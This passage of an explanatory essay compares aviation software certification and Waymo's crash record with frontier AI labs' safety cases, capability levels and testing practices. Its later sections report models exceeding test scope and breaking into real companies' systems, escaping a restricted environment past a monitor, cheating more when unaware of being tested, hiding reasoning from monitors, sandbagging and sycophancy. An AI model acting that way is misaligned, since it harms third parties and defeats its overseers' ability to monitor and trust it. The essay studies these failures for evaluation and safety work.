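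Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven almost exactly that distance without a human driver by June 2026, but largely by running a taxi service. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts every injury crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault.

Readers can work out approximate numbers of crashes from the rates and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges in the last column reflect chance variation in Waymo's count but not uncertainty in the human rate.

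| Crash outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 85–99% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The bigger uncertainty is in the human rate. Police never hear about many minor injuries, so Waymo raises the human injury figure, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, using a method from its peer-reviewed papers.

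The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used official crash reports to count the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in their first 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

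The overall results agree better than those for particular cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, its largest reduction in any city. Teoh and colleagues found 35% fewer crashes of all kinds there, their smallest reduction apart from Austin, though their injury figures imply a drop of about 76%. Streetsblog (2026), a transport news site, suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the 35% figure. The two analyses also use very different injury rates for human drivers in the city, 6.71 per million miles in Waymo's and 1.27 in the IIHS study, partly because the IIHS researchers covered the wider urban area and didn't adjust for unreported crashes.

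Teoh and colleagues caution that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes they studied were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. They add that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car "safe". Streetsblog also called the human standard too low. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It uses its safety case, not this comparison, to decide whether its cars are safe enough.

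### Deaths

The record is much less informative about deaths. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on ordinary streets, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than Kalra and Paddock's rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about one fatal crash over the distance of Waymo's first 50 million miles. Waymo was in none, but even if its cars had fatal crashes at the human rate, that would happen by chance about a third of the time.

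Over 271 million miles, the expected number of fatal crashes rises to six. Waymo has had three crashes in the most severe category, which would include any fatal ones. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, and one or none about 2% of the time. So if two or three of Waymo's crashes were fatal, the death rate alone would not prove that Waymo is safer. The expected number may also be lower than six, because Waymo's taxis seem to spend more of their time on slow streets. The large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but this is an inference from one kind of crash to another.

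Even a perfect record over this distance would fall far short of showing that aviation's standard had been met. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271 million miles takes about 11 million hours. Having no failures in that time would show only that the failure rate is below roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a bound nearly 300 times the limit for a catastrophic condition in an airliner.

### New software and new roads

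Waymo's cars did not run the same software for all those miles. A running total can hide a recent change, but the newest miles can be examined separately. At 170 million miles, Waymo reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes, which an earlier version of its data page put at 544 fewer than expected. Subtracting those figures from the latest ones leaves about 64 injury crashes in the most recent 100 million miles, against about 360 expected. That is also an 82% reduction, so the software updates and the move into more areas had not visibly made the service less safe.

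This is good evidence about the way Waymo develops and releases software, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, there would be about 21 such crashes a month instead of 11, at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving when its total reached 170 million. The company would probably notice. If the update doubled only the rate of serious crashes, there would be about five a year instead of two, which is too few to be sure of a change. Meanwhile, every car in the fleet would have the same fault. Waymo therefore has to rely on simulation, test driving and its safety case to approve an update, much as aircraft makers rely on evidence gathered before a program enters service.

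New places raise a similar problem. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this figure came from two crashes in just over half a million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles there and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has not operated. Both comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo also notes that none of its cities has much snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about how its cars would handle an icy road.

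## Whether the older process earned its safety record

Airliners have flown far more hours than Waymo's cars have driven, and the airliners' software has a very good safety record. If DO-178 produced that record, engineers who drop parts of it to accommodate neural networks are giving up protections that save lives. Dropping those parts may do little harm if the record has other causes, but then keeping them will not make a network safe either.

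### A clean record

When Rushby reviewed the evidence in 2011, nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Daniels (2014) reported much the same in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* three years later, when more than 22,000 certified jets were in service. Software had also made flying safer. Crashes in which disoriented pilots flew working aircraft into the ground caused half of all aviation deaths until software-based warning systems largely ended them.

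Rushby thought that DO-178B's rules were sound and that people applied them diligently, but that conditions in the industry also helped. Investigators study every accident and incident, and their findings shape later standards. Airliners are similar enough for one set of rules to suit them all, and they change in steps 10 or 20 years apart, so a slow standards committee can keep up. A few companies with long experience wrote most of the software, and Boeing and Airbus watched their suppliers closely. Rushby worried that manufacturers were sending more work to firms with no tradition of safety engineering and supervising them less.

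Daniels suspects that pilots also deserve some of the credit for the safety record. On a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, a unit supplying motion data failed and upset the aircraft in flight. The pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. If safety is measured by crashes, that flight counts as a success for the software.

### Level A against level B

Comparing DO-178's levels is one way to separate the standard's effect from that of the industry around it. If level A's extra objectives produce better software, level A code should contain fewer mistakes than level B code from the same industry. Andy German of QinetiQ, a British defence company, reported such a comparison in the journal CrossTalk (2003), using a study in which analysts examined software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft, without running it. German found "no significant difference in anomaly rates"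 between the two levels.

This would be damaging if the code had already passed DO-178B's checks, as Peter Amey of the software company Praxis understood it had. Daniels, who led one of the teams of analysts, says most of it had not. Daniels (2019) writes in *Thorough Test Suite?*, a message to a mailing list, that the teams did the work in about 1996, while developers were still writing the software. "Anomalies" included everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. In a second message, Daniels acknowledged that some of the software might have finished the process.

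Daniels was recalling work from more than twenty years earlier, and had quoted German's finding in 2014 without raising these objections. But his objections are serious, because a study of mostly unverified code can't show how well verification works. Even on German's reading, the comparison would cover only the little that level A adds to level B, not the 65 objectives they share.

In DO-178's favour, the FAA's designated engineer rejected the worst program, and another company supplied a replacement. The rejected program had 500 anomalies per thousand lines, against four in the best. The original supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had used a single contractor to write the code.

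### Software that met its requirements

Ladkin compiled an archive of computer-related incidents involving commercial aircraft. In Daniels's reading, the software in most of these incidents correctly implemented its requirements, but the requirements proved unsafe in some unforeseen situation.

An example is the Lufthansa A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. Jackson's *A Direct Path To Dependable Software* gives a simplified account. The designers wanted to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so they required the software to block it unless the wheels were turning. When the aircraft landed, it slid on a film of water, so its wheels did not turn and the software blocked reverse thrust, as it was required to.

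Two people died in the Warsaw crash, and fire destroyed the aircraft. The claim that software had caused no passenger crash depended partly on how crashes were counted, since people who count only cases where software violated its requirements leave this one out.

Rushby went further than Daniels and wrote that essentially all flight software failures came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. Software developers gave a different account in a NASA survey of American companies that used DO-178B, reported in *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999). The team analysed 292 replies, and about 28% of respondents had worked on a system with a software-related error serious enough to prompt a service bulletin or a mandatory safety notice. They named 146 causes, of which 69 were in requirements, 32 in design and 35 in coding.

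Requirements were still the largest source, but nearly a quarter of the causes were coding errors that had gone undetected under DO-178B. The two accounts may be compatible, because Rushby relied mainly on published incident reports, while the survey also included errors corrected before they caused an incident.

The survey also asked people who had not worked on a system with such an error how much DO-178B had contributed to the absence of errors. Only 37% called its contribution major. The rest said it was minor or that there was none.

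### What failed on the 737 MAX

Two later crashes tested Rushby's claim. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing had added MCAS to make the MAX handle like older 737s, because its larger engines changed how it handled when its nose was high. If a sensor on the side of the nose showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and on both flights that one gave a false high reading. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

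Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two grades below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. The rating allowed a design that relied on one sensor. But Boeing had not tested how crews would react to the several alarms that a false sensor reading sets off at once, and it did not tell pilots about MCAS in its manuals.

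MCAS did what its requirements specified. The mistakes were in the severity rating, the assumption about pilots and the requirements that followed from them. More thorough code coverage would not have exposed these mistakes, because the tests are based on those same requirements.

A different program on the aircraft did fail to meet its requirements. Boeing intended every MAX to warn the crew when the two sensors disagreed, but the display software gave the warning only if the airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing's engineers discovered this in 2017, but the company postponed the fix. Indonesian investigators listed the missing warning among the contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, because the warning could have helped mechanics find the faulty sensor after an earlier flight.

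The 737 MAX crashes are consistent with the narrow claim that no programming error has by itself brought down an airliner, but they disprove the broader claim that certification keeps dangerous software out of passenger service. MCAS met its requirements but was not "perfect" in Rushby's sense, because it led to two crashes. Rushby had already identified the step from system requirements to software requirements as a likely weak point.

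### Judging the people who build the aircraft

The sociologist John Downer attributes the safety record mainly to factors outside the formal rules. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) argues that regulators cannot judge a modern aircraft directly, because only its builders have the hands-on knowledge that good judgement requires, so regulators judge the builders instead.

Even a simple test raises questions that no rule settles. To see whether an engine can survive a bird strike, testers fire a bird into it at 200 knots. An airline pilots' association objected that aircraft often hit birds at higher speeds. The FAA replied that a faster bird might put less stress on the weakest part of the fan blade, but the association doubted that anyone had proved this.

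For many such judgements, the FAA relies on designated engineers who work for the manufacturers. These engineers outnumbered FAA certification employees by about three to one in 1980 and 11 to one in 1992. An internal review in 1989 found that the FAA had delegated nearly all the work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because its own staff did not know the system well enough.

This arrangement works only if the builders are trustworthy. The FAA had delegated much of the MAX's certification to Boeing. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled FAA staff about MCAS, although a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

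*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) explains why the trust has usually been justified. Manufacturers have spent decades refining one basic design, learning from its failures and avoiding large changes that would make those lessons irrelevant. They adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Regulators can therefore predict that a new airliner will be about as reliable as the last one.

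Concorde departed from that basic design. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, a far higher crash rate than that of ordinary airliners. Even without that crash, 50,000 flights would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that Concorde crashed less than about once in 17,000 flights.

Downer's account has limits. Greenwell and Knight, in *What Should Aviation Incidents Teach Us?*, studied two incidents involving software and concluded that aviation was missing important lessons. The MAX was a modest revision of a 1960s aircraft, so small changes can be dangerous too, as Downer acknowledges.

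The account also fits software less well than wings and engines. Rushby reports that the amount of flight software has doubled about every two years, which over 20 years comes to

2¹⁰ ≈ 1,000 times as much code

Most of the new code cannot be judged safe from experience with the older code, so more of the credit for the safety record goes to DO-178 or to the people who applied it.

### New suppliers and fast change

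Makers of learned components start without most of these advantages. Some, such as Daedalean, are young companies, so regulators have little history to judge them by. Developers can retrain a network in days, which makes experience with older versions less useful. Experience is also hard to pool, and Jackson complained that the software industry, unlike the car industry, had almost no shared data on failures and their causes.

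If Downer is right, developers who copy DO-178's plans and records will reproduce only part of what made airliners safe. They would also need to keep designs stable for long periods, publish their failures and begin where mistakes do little harm. Aviation regulators are doing the last by starting with functions at level C or below. But a network's ten-year record of suggesting cruising altitudes would provide little evidence about whether another network could land the aircraft safely.

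### The engineers' reply

Engineers can defend the old activities without settling what caused the safety record. A reviewer who finds a missing requirement has removed a mistake, whether or not anyone can calculate the effect on accidents. Many of the people Hayhurst and colleagues surveyed took this view of particular activities:

| Activity | Called it somewhat or extremely valuable | Would do as much, or almost as much, without the rule |
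|---|---|---|
| Traceability | 87% | 66% |
| Independent checks | 82% | 59% |
| MC/DC | 48% | 24% |

Most respondents with level A experience said MC/DC, the least popular of the three, rarely or never found errors, but 21 people said they had found safety-critical errors with it. Nearly a quarter of all respondents said that derived requirements, which arise only during design, had led to a safety-related change in the system.

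These opinions and memories do not show whether a cheaper method would have caught the same mistakes. Jackson objects that studies have yet to confirm the benefits of MC/DC. Still, the reply is a good reason to keep reviews and traceability wherever people can read what they are reviewing, including a network's requirements, its data records and the conventional code around it. Daniels adds that as long as nobody knows why DO-178B works, a company that cuts an activity to save money may cut one that matters.

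### What a fair comparison would measure

In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway report on a 2014 workshop about how to find out whether software safety standards work. They reject the argument that aviation's safety record shows its software standard works, because careful developers might both follow the standard and build safe software without one causing the other.

Workshop participants had no agreed definition of what it means for a safety standard to "work". A standard might reduce uncertainty about safety, prevent particular mistakes, keep incompetent developers out, or give certifiers the power to refuse a bad system. DO-178B succeeded in the last two senses when the C-130J program was rejected, whatever effect it has on code written by good teams. Some participants thought the best teams would build safe software without any standard.

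Researchers must also decide whether to study a standard as written or as people apply it. The two can differ widely. In the NASA survey, only 9% of respondents handled derived requirements exactly as DO-178B specifies.

Daniels proposed an experiment using existing open-source software. One team would verify it to level D. Another would verify it to level C and then do the extra work for levels B and A, recording the defects found and the effort spent. This would show what each upper level adds. But with only one team each, researchers could not tell whether a difference between levels D and C came from the rules or from the teams.

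To compare the old and new methods, researchers would need several teams using each, and a function that can be built either way. The cruising-altitude function that Collins built as a network would suit, because a conventional algorithm already does the same job. The teams should have equal budgets and start from the same description of what the aircraft needs. Researchers should plant some mistakes in that description, since many of the worst failures began with mistakes of that kind. They would then count the dangerous mistakes that remained and record which activity caught each of the others, ignoring spelling errors.

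They would have to count every unsafe output as a failure, even one that the written requirements permit. Otherwise both MCAS and a network that stayed within its error allowance would have perfect scores.

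## Which certification habits reached developers of general-purpose AI

Companies that build large language models have never had to satisfy DO-178 or ISO 26262. People use the same model to write letters, repair software and look for security flaws, so it isn't tied to a particular machine, such as an aircraft or a car, whose safety rules would apply. The companies could therefore choose which of the older engineers' habits to adopt. They adopted the safety case and acknowledged where it came from. Several of their other practices resemble certification but have a different origin or no recorded origin.

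### How safety cases arrived

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could make for a model's safety. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that safeguards are strong enough to prevent one (control), or that the model will behave well even though it could do harm (trustworthiness). For much more powerful systems, the developer could rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers (deference).

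Later that year, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) took their definition of a safety case from the British Ministry of Defence and cited the use of safety cases in aviation and nuclear power. They acknowledged that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, started a research programme on safety cases in 2024. Its researchers helped write *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which provides a template for arguing that a model cannot assist cyberattacks. The paper credits earlier templates for self-driving vehicles by Robin Bloomfield, Heidy Khlaaf and others.

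The laboratories moved more slowly. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes a commitment in Anthropic's safety policy to "develop an affirmative case" that the company has reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels. In 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report in which it argued that its Claude Opus 4 model was very unlikely to sabotage people's work. It has since published risk reports with a chapter for each type of threat, covering how its models behave, what protects against misuse and how much risk remains. These chapters contain most parts of a safety case, although they go by a different name.

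In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, describes the guidelines in more detail. A second person writes a dissent report on weaknesses in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Any senior manager reviewing the case can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The dissent report resembles the recorded doubts in Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, though there is no evidence that OpenAI got the idea there. OpenAI was still introducing these rules internally, and no laboratory appears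 to have published a complete safety case by December 2026.

### An argument that a model cannot help attackers

The template by Goemans and colleagues shows how such an argument works. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks this down until test results can support each part. For attacks of a familiar kind, the developer makes these claims:

| Subject | Claim | Support |
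|---|---|---|
| Danger | The easiest serious misuse is helping a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure | Earlier research and outside experts |
| Tasks | A set of hacking puzzles measures the skills this would take | Experiments with people, and expert opinion |
| Threshold | Reaching a cybersecurity apprentice's score would be a worrying improvement | Scores of people working without the model |
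| Result | The model does not raise a non-expert's score that far | Test results and an independent review |
| Effort | The testers got the best performance they could from the model | Better prompts, added tools and extra training |

The developer tests the easiest misuse because a model that can't help with it is unlikely to help with harder misuse. For new kinds of attack, which nobody can test beforehand, the developer promises to monitor the model after release and withdraw it if necessary. Goemans and colleagues note that harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

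The weakest step is the inference from the puzzles to real attacks. In each puzzle the solver looks for a hidden string of characters, which makes scoring easy. An attack on a power station may take weeks of work on a system whose weaknesses nobody planted. A model might fail the puzzles and still help with such an attack, for example by explaining an obscure control program. Developers who want to release a model also have a reason to choose puzzles it does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside checks on the choice, but their argument still relies on the claim that testers have considered everything relevant about the tasks, which they call "an assumption unsupported by evidence". Carmakers have the same difficulty when they claim that their test pictures represent real streets.

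A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of the time.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI can no longer argue that such a model is unable to help attackers, so it has to show that its safeguards work. That means testing whether people can get round them, as well as testing the model's abilities.

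### Levels that came from biology

OpenAI rates Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", the highest level in its safety framework. The best-documented precedent for such labels comes from biology, though they also resemble aviation's levels A to E. When Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Levels in 2023, it said it had modelled them loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous microbes. Safety engineers later compared the labels with their own standards. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, call the AI laboratories' levels a "potential analogue" of industry's safety integrity levels.

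The difference in origin affects what a level requires. Aviation's levels depend on the harm a failure would cause, and higher levels require more evidence that the software is correct. An AI laboratory sets the level according to the capabilities it finds in a model, and higher levels require stronger protection around the model, such as better security for the weights or filters that block dangerous requests. Biosafety levels work in much the same way, with more dangerous microbes requiring better containment.

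METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in every policy it examined for the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* in 2024. The 2025 edition counted twelve companies with published safety frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

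Other influences come from law and management standards. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new Californian and European rules. The framework names ISO 42001 among the standards that informed it. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, but not how engineers should verify a product.

California's law, SB 53, lets developers design their own risk practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this as a way to gather evidence for later rules. The law resembles Britain's goal-based defence standards more than DO-178's list of objectives, although the resemblance doesn't establish influence.

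The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Industry committees also wrote DO-178, but aviation regulators decided whether to accept it.

### Repeated runs and error bars

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so developers repeat a test and count how often something happens.

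Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, at 95% confidence and assuming the runs were independent.

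The number of runs matters even more for rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 43 runs is

1 − 0.999⁴³ ≈ 0.04

Testers would have about a 4% chance of seeing the behaviour, but a model that handles a million such tasks a day would produce it about 1,000 times.

Evan Miller of Anthropic explained how to report this uncertainty in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller recommended giving a standard error with every score, and pointed out that related questions provide less evidence than independent ones. If a test asks ten questions about each of 100 passages, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all ten wrong. Treating all 1,000 questions as independent makes the score look more precise than it is. On some popular tests, Miller found that the correct standard error was more than three times the one calculated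 by assuming independence.

Laboratories have adopted repeated runs more readily than error bars. Their launch announcements still commonly give a single percentage for each test, so readers cannot tell whether a small improvement over the previous model is real.

### Documents that describe good behaviour

Laboratories publish documents about how a model should behave, which are their closest equivalent to the written requirements that DO-178 calls for. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and includes sample conversations with good and bad answers. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies more on the model's judgement, but includes a short list of things a model must never do.

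Neither document is a specification in the aviation sense. A tester can't use a requirement to be honest and helpful to decide which of two careful answers to a medical question is correct. But some passages are precise enough to test. Under the constitution, Claude should behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed" (quoted in cheema 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Testers can give a model the same task with and without a sign that it is a test, and compare the results. Salay and Czarnecki's partial rules for pedestrian detectors worked in the same way.

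Developers cannot trace a passage to particular weights, so some of them read the model's written reasoning instead, much as a reviewer reads code. But a reviewer of flight code knows that the computer will run the instructions as written, whereas a model may reach its answer by steps it never wrote down. Written reasoning is becoming a weaker substitute. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. OpenAI has also found that its agents write much less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

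### Stopping rules and tolerable rates

Nobody appears to have applied structural coverage to language models, where it would be as uninformative as it is for image classifiers. Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers instead stop when they see no more accidental failures and further work on the prompts, tools and extra training brings little improvement. This is a reasonable rule for finding out what a model can do, but it depends on the testers' ingenuity, and someone may discover a better method a month after they stop.

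The laboratories have also dropped the idea that software is either correct or not. They publish rates of bad behaviour and expect some failures. For catastrophes, though, most of them have no number that anyone could check. Buhl and colleagues included one in an illustrative safety case, which treats as unacceptable a yearly chance of 10⁻⁷ or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating this by experience would take

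3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million years

Goemans and colleagues stated the threshold in words because, they wrote, nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical thresholds. Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about flight software, but aviation could rely instead on evidence of correctness, which nobody has for a language model.

### What developers retest after a change

A developer normally freezes a model's weights before release, so in that sense versions are fixed. But the product also includes hidden instructions, filters, search tools and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations, and the developer can change any of these without changing the weights.

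Early frameworks scheduled new tests by the amount of training. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a forum post about the framework's first version, reports that OpenAI planned to test for dangerous capabilities at least once for every doubling of effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). Buhl and colleagues suggested building a margin into each safety case, for instance to cover a year of expected improvement in prompts and tools, and writing a new case once the margin runs out.

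Developers also update old assessments instead of starting again. Anthropic's risk reports have sections on what has changed since the previous report. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the alignment risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.2 as a "delta", or an account of differences. Aircraft makers also reuse old evidence after a software change, but they can usually trace which functions the change affects, whereas further training can alter a model's answers on almost any subject.

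In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT with a version of its GPT-4o model that it had trained differently. The new version had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in trials with users, and the company released it even though some expert testers thought its manner seemed slightly off. The model flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company later explained that its release tests had not included one for this behaviour. The developers knew what they had changed but not what else the change would affect, so better version control would not have helped.

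### Models as testing tools

Laboratories use models both as development tools, which can introduce an error, and as verification tools, which can only miss one. Under OpenAI's new guidelines, agents find and repair faulty training environments, so their mistakes can end up in the finished model. A model that scores answers is a development tool if its scores decide what the trained model learns, and a verification tool if it scores the same answers only in a final test.

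Nobody qualifies these models in the aviation sense, though some developers check them. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, researchers built a monitor to find cases in which models cheated on tests. They repeatedly adjusted it to reduce false alarms, then compared its findings with cases people had found by hand. The report gives its results as minimum figures because the monitor might have missed some cheating. This is good practice, but the cases people found are probably easier to detect than the ones they missed.

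Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records that missed an incident. Anthropic ran the search with AI agents after discovering that models might have reached the internet during security tests, and found three break-ins to real companies' systems. While preparing files for METR, staff discovered a set of records that also involved internet access but that the agents had missed, and these contained a fourth incident.

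Anthropic then searched 481 million records. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records it picked out. This search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. Four is a small number for checking a tool, though. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four with a probability of

0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

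The reviewer also belonged to the same model family as the models it reviewed, so it might share their mistakes about what counts as harmless. There is even less reason to expect independent errors from models that share much of their training than from Knight and Leveson's students.

A model may also try to get past the monitor that watches it in service. 凤凰网科技 reports an AISI experiment in which models tried to leave a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

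### Models that suspect a test

Unlike flight code, language models sometimes react to being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a pre-release test in which Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act differently as a result, so developers also try to measure the effect. According to cheema, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity during its behaviour tests, and a judge score the results. In 43% of the tests, the judge linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't adjust the test results to account for the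 awareness.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in one case. The task was a trap that gave the model an easy way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with a fall from 57% to 53%. By this measure Fable 5.2 failed the constitution's requirement to behave consistently, and a tester who used only the labelled version would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold.

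The experiment took a couple of days and used a single trap, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but Anthropic's security tests show the opposite danger, because a set-up mistake connected the models to real companies when they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. An engineer testing flight code on the ground can use the real flight computer and imitate the sensors, but someone testing whether a model will attack a power station can't use a real one, and a poor imitation may reveal to the model that it is being tested.

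### The critique from system safety

Heidy Khlaaf, whose earlier templates influenced AISI's, is also a leading critic of what the laboratories have done. In a 2023 paper on assessing AI-based systems, Khlaaf argued that general-purpose models have too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate their risks without defining where and how people will use them, and proposed giving each application an operational design domain, as carmakers do. In 2025 Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West accused AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", or replacing established methods and terms with vaguer ones.

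Drawing on Leveson's work, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology makes the related objection that no test of a model alone can establish safety, because safety depends on how people, organisations and machines work together. A harmless model can become dangerous when a hospital connects it to prescription software and gives nurses no time to check its answers.

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for departing from the practice of older industries. There, engineers start a safety case when they start the design, list the hazards, and keep the argument up to date until the product goes out of use. AI safety cases mostly cover whether a finished model is safe to release, and the evidence they give is that testers found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with calling an aircraft safe because it didn't crash in tests, when its safety comes from decisions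 made throughout its design. They also ask why a badly specified goal should count as a hazard only if it could kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars, the kind of harm that Clymer and colleagues considered.

The usual reply is that a general-purpose model has no single use to analyse. Buhl and colleagues, who worked at a research institute rather than a laboratory, made this point most explicitly when they wrote that a safety case for such a model need not be limited to one use, because in its normal setting many people use it for whatever they like. OpenAI instead says it falls short of aviation's rigour because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

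The reply is convincing for some dangers. A person could seek help with a biological weapon in any conversation, so it makes sense to test whether a model has the knowledge, whatever product it is in. The reply is much less convincing where the use is already clear. The tests in which Claude models broke into real systems had one purpose, known tools and a known network. An analyst could have asked beforehand what would happen if an agent told to attack a simulated company reached a real one. The answer would have led to a check of the network connection, without anyone needing to understand the model's weights.

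In 2022 Khlaaf worked with OpenAI staff on a hazard analysis framework for Codex, a narrower model that writes code. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines also move towards what Feakins and colleagues want, because they cover training, containment and monitoring before a model is finished. Developers could carry out a hazard analysis for each of their main products. Companies that build their own products on a model would have to do much of the analysis themselves, since the laboratory may not know what they have connected the model to.
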